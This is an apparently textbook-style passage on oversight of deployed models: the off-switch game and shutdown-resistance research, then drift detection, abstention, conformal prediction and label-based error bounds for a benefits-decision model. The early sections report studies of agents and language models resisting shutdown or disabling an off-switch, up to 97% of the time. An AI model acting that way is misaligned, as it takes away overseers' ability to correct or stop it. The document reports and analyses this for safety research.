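*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats interruption as information. A robot whose only objective is the human's benefit is considering an action. The human overseer knows the action's value, but the robot does not. The robot can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or defer to her by proposing the action and letting her either permit it or switch the robot off.

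Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Then:

- acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- deferring to a perfect overseer is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational overseer is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, because such an overseer blocks an action exactly when it would do harm. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

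Real overseers make mistakes. If she errs at a rate e in both directions, blocking good actions and permitting bad ones equally often, deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. The equal error rates are a simplification, because in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model the overseer errs less when more is at stake. She permits an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable overseer. With β = 10, she would wrongly block the good action 27% of the time but permit the bad one only 12% of the time, and deferring would be worth about 5.4.

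The environment then drifts. The action was good 99% of the time when the designers tested the system and is now good 80% of the time, but the system still uses the old figure. It therefore calculates the value of acting as 9.7 and of deferring as 9.9 − 10.1e, so it stops deferring once the overseer errs more than about 2% of the time. If she errs 10% of the time, deferring to her is worth 6.8 at the true probabilities and acting alone is worth 4, but the system acts alone and loses 2.8 on average each time. Oversight has meanwhile become more useful, since a perfect overseer would have added 0.2 per decision before the drift and would add 4 after it.

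Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of deferring = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

E[π′] is the average rate at which the overseer's probability of permitting an action rises with the action's value, so it measures how closely her choices track that value. P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot becomes more certain, σ² and the first term both shrink to zero, leaving only the loss from mistaken corrections, so a robot with no uncertainty defers only to an overseer who never errs.

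The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one gets little done. Drift can create a mismatch between uncertainty and evidence, as the reform of the eligibility rules did for the benefits model.

### Objections and later work

The game assumes an agent that is already trying to benefit the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such an agent a difficult open problem. It instead offers a way to modify any goal so that the agent shuts down on command and neither prevents nor causes button presses. An agent modified in this way is "corrigible", meaning that it accepts correction.

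Another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the human is the robot's only source of information about its objective. If the robot could get that information elsewhere, it might disable the switch, learn the objective, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this dependence on the human as a third condition for deference, besides calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational overseer. It also cites Milli and colleagues, who showed that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that obeys instructions. That argument favours disobedience only if the agent has a good model of those preferences, which it may not have after drift.

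*The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a result by Garber and colleagues that even well-aligned agents can resist shutdown when they know things their overseer does not. For example, an agent that has read a document the overseer has not seen may treat her veto as ill-informed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from the version of the game with private information and gives a small set of reward functions that it says guarantee corrigibility. Its formal definitions cover truthfulness, avoiding irreversible actions and keeping the off button working, which requires that an agent that waits and receives the command "off" is then switched off.

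*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restated the problem for any beliefs the robot may hold. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) go further by having the robot learn the human's preferences from examples of her choices. If she sometimes errs and the robot has no uncertainty, it never defers. In 1,000 simulations where the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons, it never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does. If communicating is a burden on the human, a robot without uncertainty does not defer even to a perfectly rational human, because asking would burden her and could not change its decision.

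Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that do not represent uncertainty. They find that uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for deferring to a fallible overseer, and a model can report uncertainty that is far too low. They also count every choice not to defer as disabling the switch, even when the robot does nothing. Their simulations therefore measure whether deferring is worthwhile, not whether a system would sabotage its controls.

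Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions the theorems that predict resistance to shutdown. In one of them, Thornley shows that an agent that expects better results if the shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the press, given six assumptions about its preferences. Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. An emphatic request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that gives weight to people's wishes may prefer complying with a request to defying it.

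A second theorem, by Krakovna and Kramar, assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Training then places no limits on what the agent does in new situations, and most of the possible functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that current systems generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. His reply is strongest when the new situation shares recognisable features with the old ones, and drift may not preserve those features. His argument also concerns shutdown requests meant to avert an existential catastrophe, so it doesn't rule out resistance to shutdown during an ordinary task.

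In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found that thirteen language models differed widely in how often they resisted shutdown. Some resisted up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind attribute such resistance to ambiguous instructions, and Thorstad reports that clearer instructions eliminated it in the three models those researchers tested.

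In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) try to remove the incentive by training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. The training penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so it learns to pick a length at random and do as well as it can in that run. Cullen and colleagues report that, in environments unlike those it was trained in, such an agent was significantly less likely to accept a loss to influence when it would shut down. This is encouraging evidence about drift, but it does not cover every kind of change.

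Thorstad argues that this training makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or extend the run and collect 100. An agent with no preference about length chooses each option half the time and averages about 50 coins, while an ordinary agent nearly always gets 100. He notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise the problem, since their measure of usefulness compares performance only within runs of the same length.

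### When overrides distort the data

The benefits model does not choose actions to earn rewards, so it has no way of learning to avoid an off-switch. But overrides still change the data that the office uses to monitor and retrain it. Suppose that at launch staff review the 500 claims that look most doubtful, and that these contain 150 of the week's 600 errors. Staff correct all 150. The office could then calculate four different error rates:

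| What the office counts | Errors | Claims | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers on all claims | 600 | 10,000 | 6% |
| Final decisions, after corrections | 450 | 10,000 | 4.5% |
| Only the claims that staff did not review | 450 | 9,500 | 4.7% |
| Only the claims that staff reviewed | 150 | 500 | 30% |

The second figure describes what claimants experience. Like Sarsa's value for the doorway, it measures the model and the interruptions together. The risk limit applies to the model deciding alone, so the office needs the first figure. A monitor might leave out the reviewed claims because a person made the final decision on them, and so report 4.7%.

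The gap matters more after the reform of the eligibility rules, when total errors rise to 1,100. If the reviewed claims again contain a quarter of them, the other 9,500 claims contain 825 errors, so the monitor reads 8.7%. That is below the 10% limit, although the model's true error rate is 11%.

Retraining can carry the distortion into the model. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories from an agent's training data is likely to introduce its own bias. In the office, dropping the reviewed claims would remove many of the hard cases the model has most to learn from. Training only on the reviewed claims would make doubtful claims seem far more common than they are. The office also has to save the model's original answer next to the correction, because overwriting it destroys the evidence that the model was wrong.

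Random review gives a fair estimate of the error rate. If staff draw 100 of the 500 claims they review each week at random from all 10,000, they should find about 6 errors a week at launch and 11 after the reform. One week's count is too noisy to distinguish the two reliably, but over four weeks the expected counts are 24 and 44. However, at the 30% rate, another 100 doubtful claims would have contained about 30 errors, so random review leaves up to 24 more mistakes a week uncorrected. Fewer are missed if the office makes room for the random claims by dropping the least doubtful ones on its list.

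Weighting lets the office use targeted reviews as well. Each reviewed claim counts as 1 divided by its probability of being reviewed. Suppose the office flags 1,000 claims as doubtful, of which 33% are wrong, and 3% of the other 9,000 are wrong. Staff review 450 of the flagged claims and 50 of the rest, chosen at random within each group. On average they find 148.5 errors in the first group and 1.5 in the second. Each reviewed claim in the first group counts as 1,000/450, or about 2.2 claims, and each in the second counts as 9,000/50, or 180. The weighted total averages 330 + 270 = 600, the true number of errors.

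These weights stay valid under drift because the office sets the review probabilities itself. But the estimate is unstable, because one extra error among the 50 reviewed unflagged claims raises it by 180. Reviewing more unflagged claims would make it more stable. If staff never review them, weighting can't make up for the missing answers. If caseworkers choose claims by instinct, the office has to estimate the probabilities, and those estimates may go out of date.

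An intervention can prevent the outcome that would have shown whether a model's prediction was right. Suppose a hospital model warns of sepsis, doctors treat the patient at once, and she stays well. The record can look like a false alarm, and a model retrained on many such records may learn that the warning signs are harmless. Withholding treatment from randomly chosen patients would show what happens without it, but would endanger them. The hospital can at least record the warning and the treatment together, and mark what would have happened without treatment as unknown.

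## What a model can show about its own unreliability

Random review gives the benefits office a fair estimate of its model's error rate, but it takes staff time. Operators therefore also monitor quantities that a computer can calculate for every claim without knowing the right answer. This lets them detect some kinds of drift within a few dozen claims, but other kinds don't show up in these quantities at all.

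### Signals and how to compute them

A two-sample test checks whether two collections of data could have come from the same distribution. In monitoring, one collection is a reference window from a time when the model worked well, and the other is a recent window. The test can compare raw inputs, such as income and household size, or embeddings, the lists of numbers in which a neural network represents its inputs. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, measure the distance between the two windows by the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

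MMD² = ‖average of φ(r) over the recent window − average of φ(r′) over the reference window‖²

Here r and r′ are embeddings, and φ turns each into a longer list of features. Nobody has to write φ out, because the square expands into averages of a similarity function, the kernel:

MMD² = average similarity within the recent window + average similarity within the reference window − 2 × average similarity between the windows

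If these averages are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.40, MMD² is 0.50 + 0.48 − 0.80 = 0.18. Without drift, all three would be about equal and MMD² would be close to zero. To find out whether 0.18 is large, the office can shuffle the claims between the windows 1,000 times and recalculate MMD² each time. If fewer than 50 shuffles give 0.18 or more, the difference is significant at the 5% level. A test like this should detect the covariate shift in which employers turn their staff into contractors.

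Lamaakal and colleagues also track predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H(x) = − sum over y of p(y|x) log p(y|x)

With two possible answers, entropy runs from 0 for complete certainty to 0.69 for an even split. Suppose the model's confidence is 96% on employees' claims and 86% on self-employed people's claims. If the self-employed share of claims then rises from 20% to 70%, average entropy rises from 0.22 to 0.33.

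Calibration error requires labels, meaning right answers that somebody has established. The office sorts the labelled claims into bins by confidence and compares accuracy with average confidence in each:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of claims in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose staff check 500 random claims after the eligibility reform. The model gave 300 of them 98% confidence and got 92% right, and it gave the other 200 88% confidence and got 84.5% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.035 = 0.05, whereas a perfectly calibrated model would show about 0.01 by chance on a sample this size. If the model had instead given every claim 89% confidence, its calibration error would be zero, because it got 89% right overall, but its confidence wouldn't help staff choose which claims to check.

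*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares several label-free monitors on language models that choose from a numbered list of options and give each a probability. Each simulated stream had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 from a shifted source. The table gives the percentage of streams in which each monitor detected the shift, first for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and then for one with 4 billion.

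| Monitor | New subject matter | Requests that no listed option covers | Changed mix of right answers | False alarms without shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of each embedding from the reference data | 97 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 5 |
| Highest option probability | 98 / 97 | 98 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 5 |
| Entropy | 33 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 |
| Counts of the model's answers | 97 / 94 | 94 / 98 | 95 / 99 | 6 / 10 |

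The weak result for entropy is a reason not to rely on it alone. In the test reported in the third column, some news topics became much more common than others, but each article still looked ordinary, so monitors that score items one at a time detected nothing. Counting how often the model gave each answer revealed the change after about 36 items. The office could do the same with its refusals, which normally make up 20% of decisions. But this count would not detect the benefits reform either, because the model still refuses 2,000 claims a week.

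### Why no label-free monitor can detect pure concept shift

Take any monitor that receives the inputs x₁, …, xₙ, along with whatever a fixed model computes from them, and let a(x₁, …, xₙ) be the probability that it then raises an alarm. Now imagine two worlds. The old eligibility rules apply in world A and the new ones in world B, so the worlds share P(x) and differ only in P(y|x). If claims arrive independently, the probability of an alarm in either world is

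sum over all x₁, …, xₙ of P(x₁) × … × P(xₙ) × a(x₁, …, xₙ)

P(y|x) does not appear in this formula, so the probability is the same in both worlds, whatever the size of the network or the length of the window. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 5% of weeks in world A will raise an alarm in 5% of weeks in world B, however many errors the reform causes.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports the corresponding check on 1.37 million consumer loans. Solozobov flipped the recorded outcomes of 3% of loans in the first year of monitoring, rising to 25% in later years, and changed nothing else. The readings of his four monitors did not change. He presents this as a check on his software rather than a discovery, since the monitors never receive the outcomes.

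The proof does not cover concept shift that accompanies a change in the inputs, and researchers can make progress there by assuming that the two are connected. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor based on disagreement between models, with guarantees on both missed failures and false alarms under certain assumptions. Such a monitor suits inputs on which plausible models disagree because the training data did not settle the answer. It would not detect that the benefits model now wrongly refuses some parents, because any model trained under the old savings ceiling would also refuse them. The best way to detect that kind of change is to have an employee read the official gazette.

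### Alarms that mean nothing

The opposite fault is too many alarms. Suppose the office tests 50 independent features every week at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, each test has a 95% chance of staying quiet, and the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92

On average the office gets 2.5 false alarms a week, and staff will soon stop investigating them. Testing each feature at the 0.1% level cuts false alarms to about one every 20 weeks, but the tests then miss smaller real changes.

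With 10,000 claims a week, tests also detect changes too small to matter. If the share of claimants who rent rises from 50% to 52%, the difference is significant at the 1% level, though it may have no effect on the model's accuracy. Monitors can also stay above their alarm thresholds for years when the population keeps changing. Solozobov trained a model on loans from 2008 and compared each later year with 2008. The monitor for changes in the borrowers' features exceeded its alarm threshold every year from 2009 to 2018, before he added any artificial drift, and all four monitors did from 2012. A constant alarm doesn't help an operator decide when to act. Retraining the model and updating the reference year would have reduced the problem.

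Knowing that a real and sizeable shift has occurred is not enough to determine its effect on accuracy. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, illustrate this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a faulty database join records zeros for people who are listening as much as before. Leest and colleagues simulated both cases and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, without new labels. A method that assumes the customers have changed was off by 0.01 when they had and by 0.16 when the join had failed. A method that assumes a recording fault was off by 0.05 when the join had failed and by 0.41 when the customers had changed. Assuming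 that the score had stayed the same gave errors of 0.09 and 0.12, so choosing the wrong explanation was worse than not adjusting at all.

### Abstention and the risk–coverage curve

If a model's confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the office can let it decide the confident cases and abstain on the rest. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and should lower selective risk. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold.

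At launch, the 500 most doubtful claims contain 150 of the 600 errors. Suppose the 2,000 most doubtful contain 440. Suppose also that all 500 new errors after the reform fall among the other 8,000 claims, because those were clear-cut under the old rules.

| Claims passed to staff | Coverage | Selective risk at launch | Selective risk after the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6% | 11% |
| 500 | 95% | 4.7% | 10% |
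| 2,000 | 80% | 2% | 8.3% |

At launch, abstaining on a fifth of the claims cuts the error rate by two thirds, though it sends staff four times as many claims as they can review. After the reform, abstaining cuts the error rate by only a quarter. The threshold still passes the same claims, because the model's confidence depends only on the claim. One of these claims comes from a mother whose savings lie between the old ceiling and the new one, and the model still refuses it with 99% confidence.

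Recalibration does not solve this. The office could use freshly labelled claims to lower the model's stated confidence until it averages 89%, which would make the confidence accurate on average. But the usual methods keep the claims in the same order. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that a model abstaining on a given share of cases will then still abstain on the same cases and make the same errors on the rest. To do better, it needs a score that ranks the claims differently, for example from an ensemble of models or from a second model trained to predict the first one's mistakes. Neither would rank the mother's claim correctly until it had learned from decisions under the new rules.

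Under covariate shift, a fixed threshold can still work if the model's confidence remains accurate for each kind of claim, but Rabanser and Papernot found that confidence tends not to stay accurate. They tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted images and a cancer detector on images from another hospital. As the shift grew, the classifiers fell further behind an ideal one that abstains on its own errors first, so abstaining removed mistakes less effectively.

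### Tests of abstention under shift

The best-known early study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019), tested classifiers on deliberately corrupted data. Uncertainty estimates got worse as the corruption increased, and those from ensembles of neural networks remained the most reliable.

Saeed and colleagues tested whether declining to answer when a model's confidence is low can keep the error rate below a limit. They used a statistical procedure to set the confidence threshold from ordinary data and two shifted datasets, which they did not use again. The threshold was chosen so that, on similar data, the error rate among answered cases should stay below 10% with 90% probability. They then tested each model on nine other shifted datasets after each of three training runs, for a total of 27 tests per model.

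When the threshold applied to the model's highest option probability, the smaller model's error rate exceeded 10% in 15 of the 27 tests, with an average of 16%. The larger model's error rate exceeded 10% in 5 tests. A learned score, which also used the gap between the top two options and the number of options, reduced these counts to 5 and 3. With the learned score, the smaller model answered 38% of the shifted cases instead of 43%, while the larger answered about 56% with either score. The learned score probably helped because a probability of 60% means something different with 77 options than with two. All three runs used the same cases, so the counts are less informative than those from 27 separate tests would be.

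Under some shifts, no confidence threshold made the model's answers reliable. On a set of bank customers' messages with 77 possible categories and a set of financial tweets, the smaller model got 30% to 60% of answers wrong even among the 5% it was most confident about. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, so that every possible answer was wrong, their full system abstained in only about 40% of cases.

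A stricter limit did not help much either. With a target error rate of 5%, the full system met the target only by abstaining on all the shifted cases with the smaller model and on nearly all with the larger. Proving such a low error rate requires more labelled cases than the few hundred available for certification.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a range, or a set of answers, with a known chance of containing the right one. Suppose the benefits office also has a model that estimates weekly awards. Staff establish the right award for 999 past claims that the model was not trained on, and rank the model's errors by size. The 900th smallest error is €12, so the office reports each new estimate with a range of €12 either side. At least 90% of these ranges should contain the right award.

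The guarantee comes from ranking the new claim's error with the 999 old ones. If it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 900. With n old claims and a permitted miss rate α, the office uses the old error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the ranges will be wide.

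The places are equally likely only if the old and new claims are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of the data. Independent claims from one fixed distribution meet this condition. Drift violates it because new errors tend to be larger than the old ones. The guarantee also holds only on average over all claimants, so the ranges could miss the right award for 40% of the seasonal farm workers and still meet the overall target.

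Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured how far coverage (the share of predicted ranges that contain the right value) can fall. They compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, aiming for 95% coverage and tuning every method on the original data only. On new data from the same distribution, the conformal methods achieved at least 94.6% coverage on every dataset. Lawal and colleagues then tested conditions outside the training data, such as concrete older than any tested specimen, a new engine fault, and an air-quality sensor moving from autumn into winter. Average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give a range, and no method was consistently better than the others.

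The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. It corrects for covariate shift if the weights are right and the old data contain enough similar cases. Under the severe shifts, it gave no useful range for 85% of cases on average, which is sensible when the old data contain little information about the new conditions. Even so, among the few concrete specimens for which it did give a useful range, the range contained the true value only 67% of the time. Some Gaussian-process models, which widen their ranges far from the training data, reached full coverage, but their ranges were twice as wide as the full spread of the values being predicted, too wide to be useful to an engineer.

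An operator can test exchangeability as cases arrive by betting against it. The stake tends to grow if new cases rank unusually high or low among the old ones. If the data are exchangeable, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. But the test depends on the score that ranks the cases. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a large shift that leaves the ranks looking ordinary. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) gives a more worrying example, in which a test set up on handwritten digits failed to detect a specially weighted collection of handwritten letters.

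### Adjusting the ranges as errors arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, does without exchangeability. It changes the working miss rate after every case:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target, α(t) is the working level and γ is the step size. The error term err(t) is 1 if the range missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, one miss lowers the working level from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055. The office then uses the 945th smallest error instead of the 900th, which widens the next range. Each success raises the level by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

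Adding up the updates over T cases gives

average miss rate − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT)

The working level cannot move far outside the interval from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the range becomes infinite and cannot miss, which pushes the level back up. If it rises above 1, the range is empty and always misses, which pushes the level back down. If the level starts at 0.1, the average miss rate after 1,000 cases is therefore within 0.95/(0.05 × 1,000), or 1.9 percentage points, of the target. This bound holds under any drift, including the benefits reform.

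The guarantee covers only the long-run average. The ranges may miss many times in a row just after a reform and be needlessly wide later. They may also keep missing for one group while working for everyone else. A larger γ makes the ranges adapt to drift faster but also vary more from case to case.

The update also needs prompt labels, because err(t) is unknown until somebody establishes the right answer. Solozobov puts the usual delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. With a six-month delay, the office would be using last winter's errors to adjust this summer's ranges. Appeals would be a poor source of labels, since people rarely appeal against an award that is too high. The office could instead review 100 randomly chosen claims a week and run the update on those, so 1,000 cases would take ten weeks. It could also use these labels to put an upper bound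 on the model's error rate directly.

### Whether language models do better

A language model can state its confidence in words or decline to answer. Apart from chance, both responses depend only on the text it receives, so the impossibility argument applies to them too. One advantage of a language model is that the office can put the new regulations into the prompt. The rules then become part of the input, so the model's answers and confidence can change with them. This works only for changes that someone in the office knows about, and the model may still misapply the new rules.

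A larger model helps, but its confidence is still unreliable under shift. Without further training, the larger of Saeed and colleagues' two main models had an average calibration error of 0.18 on shifted data, against 0.29 for the smaller one. On the bank messages, the larger model's calibration error was 0.40 and its accuracy was 55%, down from 91% on ordinary data. Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks and rescaling the probabilities reduced the average calibration error to about 0.08 for both models. The plain highest-probability threshold did badly on the smallest model but never exceeded the 10% limit on a third model, Phi-4-mini. A method that works on one language model may therefore fail on another.

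Giving a model an explicit way to decline seems to help. When half the requests fell outside the listed options and "none of the above" was among the choices, the untrained models were right 68% and 87% of the time, four or five points below their accuracy on ordinary data. In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, Chandrasekaran (2026) trains a small language model to answer "yes", "no" or "to be decided", using examples in which the third answer is correct. The model was right on 83% of 44,597 held-out cases. Those cases came from the same collection as its training data, so the result does not show that it would recognise unfamiliar ones.

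All of these models are small by current standards, and Saeed and colleagues measured confidence from the models' internal probabilities rather than from their statements in words. The results are therefore weak evidence about the largest commercial models, whose suppliers may not give customers access to those probabilities. An office that rents such a model would have to collect the model's stated confidences on recently checked claims and measure their calibration itself. It would have to do so again whenever the provider changes the model, because claims stated with 90% confidence may have a different error rate in the new version.

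## Deciding when to intervene

When a drift alarm goes off in the benefits office, someone still has to choose a response. The main options differ in how long they take and which faults they repair.

| Response | Delay and cost | Effect after the eligibility reform |
|---|---|---|
| Collect labels | Staff can check 500 claims a week, which uses all their review time | Reveals the 11% error rate but corrects only the checked claims |
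| Recalibrate | Minutes of computing, once labels exist | Lowers the stated confidence but leaves the decisions as they are |
| Abstain | Immediate, but staff can take only 500 claims a week | Passes on doubtful claims, while the new errors look clear-cut |
| Roll back | Hours, if an older version is available | None, since the older version learned the old rules |
| Retrain | Weeks, plus testing | Repairs the model once it has enough decisions made under the new rules |
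| Stop | Within a day, with a backlog of 9,500 claims a week | Ends the wrongful refusals but makes about 7,000 eligible people wait |

Retraining takes weeks partly because examples are scarce. The reform affects 5% of claims, so a random sample of 500 contains only about 25 of them. Staff could find more by picking out claims from parents with savings, but that would take time from the random checks.

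### How many labels are enough

Suppose staff check n randomly chosen claims and find an error rate r. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the true error rate R is higher than r by ε or more:

P(R ≥ r + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Let δ be the risk of a wrong bound that the office accepts. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

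R ≤ r + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The last term is the radius. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the same radius as one way to bound a model's error before deployment.

Suppose the office lets the model keep deciding only while this bound is at most 10%, its risk limit. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00. If staff check 400 claims and find 24 errors, the radius is √(3.00/800), or 6.1 percentage points, and the bound is 12.1%, so the office would stop a healthy system. If the observed error rate stays at 6%, lowering the bound to 10% requires a radius of 4 percentage points, and therefore 3.00/(2 × 0.04²), or about 940 labels. Staff would need nearly two weeks to produce them.

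Much of this demand comes from the inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1, including losses that vary far more than a 6% error rate does. When each answer is either right or wrong, the office can use the binomial distribution instead. The exact upper bound is then about 8.3%, the error rate at which there is a 5% chance of 24 or fewer errors in 400 answers, so the healthy system passes.

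Repeated checks weaken both bounds, because a bound with a 5% chance of failing each week can be expected to fail up to two or three times a year. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of checks. For 52 weekly checks, ln(52/0.05) is 6.95, and the number of labels needed rises from 940 to about 2,170, which is more than four weeks of review time for each weekly decision. The exact bound for 24 errors in 400 rises from 8.3% to about 10.6%, just over the limit.

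The counts also vary by chance. With the exact bound and no correction for repeated testing, the office would accept up to 29 errors in 400. A model with a true error rate of 6% would pass in about 87% of weeks, and one with a rate of 11% in fewer than 1%. This is a good test, but the office would still stop the 6% model, which is healthy, six or seven times a year.

### Proving safety or proving harm

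Under that rule, a model has to stop unless the labels show that it is safe. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, instead let the model run unless there is evidence of harm. Their monitor raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the current error exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance. They argue that many shifts are benign and that needless alarms make a model more expensive to run. In one test, they distorted images of handwritten digits and fed them to a network trained on clean ones. Only sliding the digits sideways consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerated 10 points, although it is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye.

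With 500 labels, the Hoeffding radius is 5.5 points. Given the 10% limit, a rule that requires proof of safety stops the model unless the observed error is 4.5% or less, while a rule that requires proof of harm stops it only if the observed error exceeds 15.5%. The first rule would stop the model at launch, and the second would leave it running after the reform. If the observed error were 11%, proving that the true error is above 10% would take about 15,000 labels with Hoeffding's inequality, or about 2,500 with the exact bound, which is five weeks' work.

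A monitor that averages over its whole history can be slow to detect a recent rise in error. For data that drift over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas, like Zhang and colleagues, test the average error since monitoring began. If the benefits model ran at 6% for a year before the reform and at 11% afterwards, that average would not exceed 10% for another 208 weeks. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and acting when any test raises an alarm. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ steps, so an office that can tolerate one every 100 weeks would set δ to 0.01.

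Zhang and colleagues supplement scarce labels with predictions from a second model. Suppose the second model flags 8% of the decisions on all the week's claims as wrong. On the claims that staff have checked, it flags 7%, while staff find 6% wrong. It overestimates the error rate by one point on those claims, so the corrected estimate for all claims is 8 − 1 = 7%. This correction keeps the estimate unbiased however poor the second model is, and a good second model makes the estimate more precise.

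In a test on increasingly noisy images, with one true label and 15 guessed labels per step, the average error crossed the limit at step 600. The method that combined both kinds of label raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for true labels alone. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a test that allowed less would take longer to detect the problem. After the benefits reform, guesses from a second model that had also learned the old rules would add little.

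### Drift2Act step by step

Drift2Act, a controller by Lamaakal and colleagues, combines a label-based bound with a choice among responses and runs the same steps for each new input.

It first computes its signals: embedding distance, entropy, calibration error, how well a classifier can tell recent inputs from reference ones, and the largest shift within any subgroup.

It then updates its belief, a set of probabilities for four possibilities: no drift, covariate shift, concept shift, and drift confined to a subgroup. Each new probability is proportional to the one carried over from the last step multiplied by how well the signals fit that possibility. Suppose the carried-over probabilities are 90%, 4%, 3% and 3%, and the fits are 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3. The products add up to 0.134, and dividing each by that sum gives new probabilities of 67%, 24%, 2% and 7%. Lamaakal and colleagues trained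 this step on artificial drift whose type they knew. In most of their concept-shift examples the inputs stay the same, so only the calibration signal can reveal the change, which isn't available until labels arrive.

Next the controller draws a uniform random sample from a window of 1,024 inputs and asks for any labels it lacks. It requests 8 in quiet periods, 32 when the signals are strong or the bound is within two points of the limit, and 64 when the bound exceeds the limit. The total budget is 3,000 labels, and each arrives 50 steps late. The upper bound is the observed error plus a radius that stays valid for every sample size, so the controller may look at the results before deciding whether to buy more labels:

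radius = √(ln(π²n²/(6δ))/(2n))

The controller divides δ further among the time steps.

If the bound is within a set limit, 20% in the experiments, the controller may do nothing, recalibrate, adapt the model to recent unlabelled inputs, or request more labels. It scores each option by its expected gain, averaged over the drift beliefs, minus a weighted penalty. Before weighting, the penalty is 1 unit for adapting, 0.2 for recalibrating and 0.05 for each label. The gains come from simulated drift.

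With an illustrative weight of 0.3 and an 80% belief in covariate shift, adapting scores 0.30, recalibrating 0.25 and requesting eight labels 0.16. (The other 20% is split evenly between concept shift and no drift.) If the 80% belief is in concept shift instead, requesting labels scores 0.51 and adapting only 0.02. The low score for adapting makes sense because adapting trains the model to be more confident on recent inputs, and after a change in the rules this would make it more confident in wrong answers.

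If the bound exceeds the limit, the controller abstains and hands cases to a fallback. It also schedules a rollback, provided 400 steps have passed since the last one. Otherwise it schedules a retraining, provided 800 steps have passed since the last retraining. These waiting periods keep it from replacing the model repeatedly. The controller doesn't use the beliefs to choose between rollback and retraining, so after the benefits reform it would try a useless rollback first.

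### Results for Drift2Act

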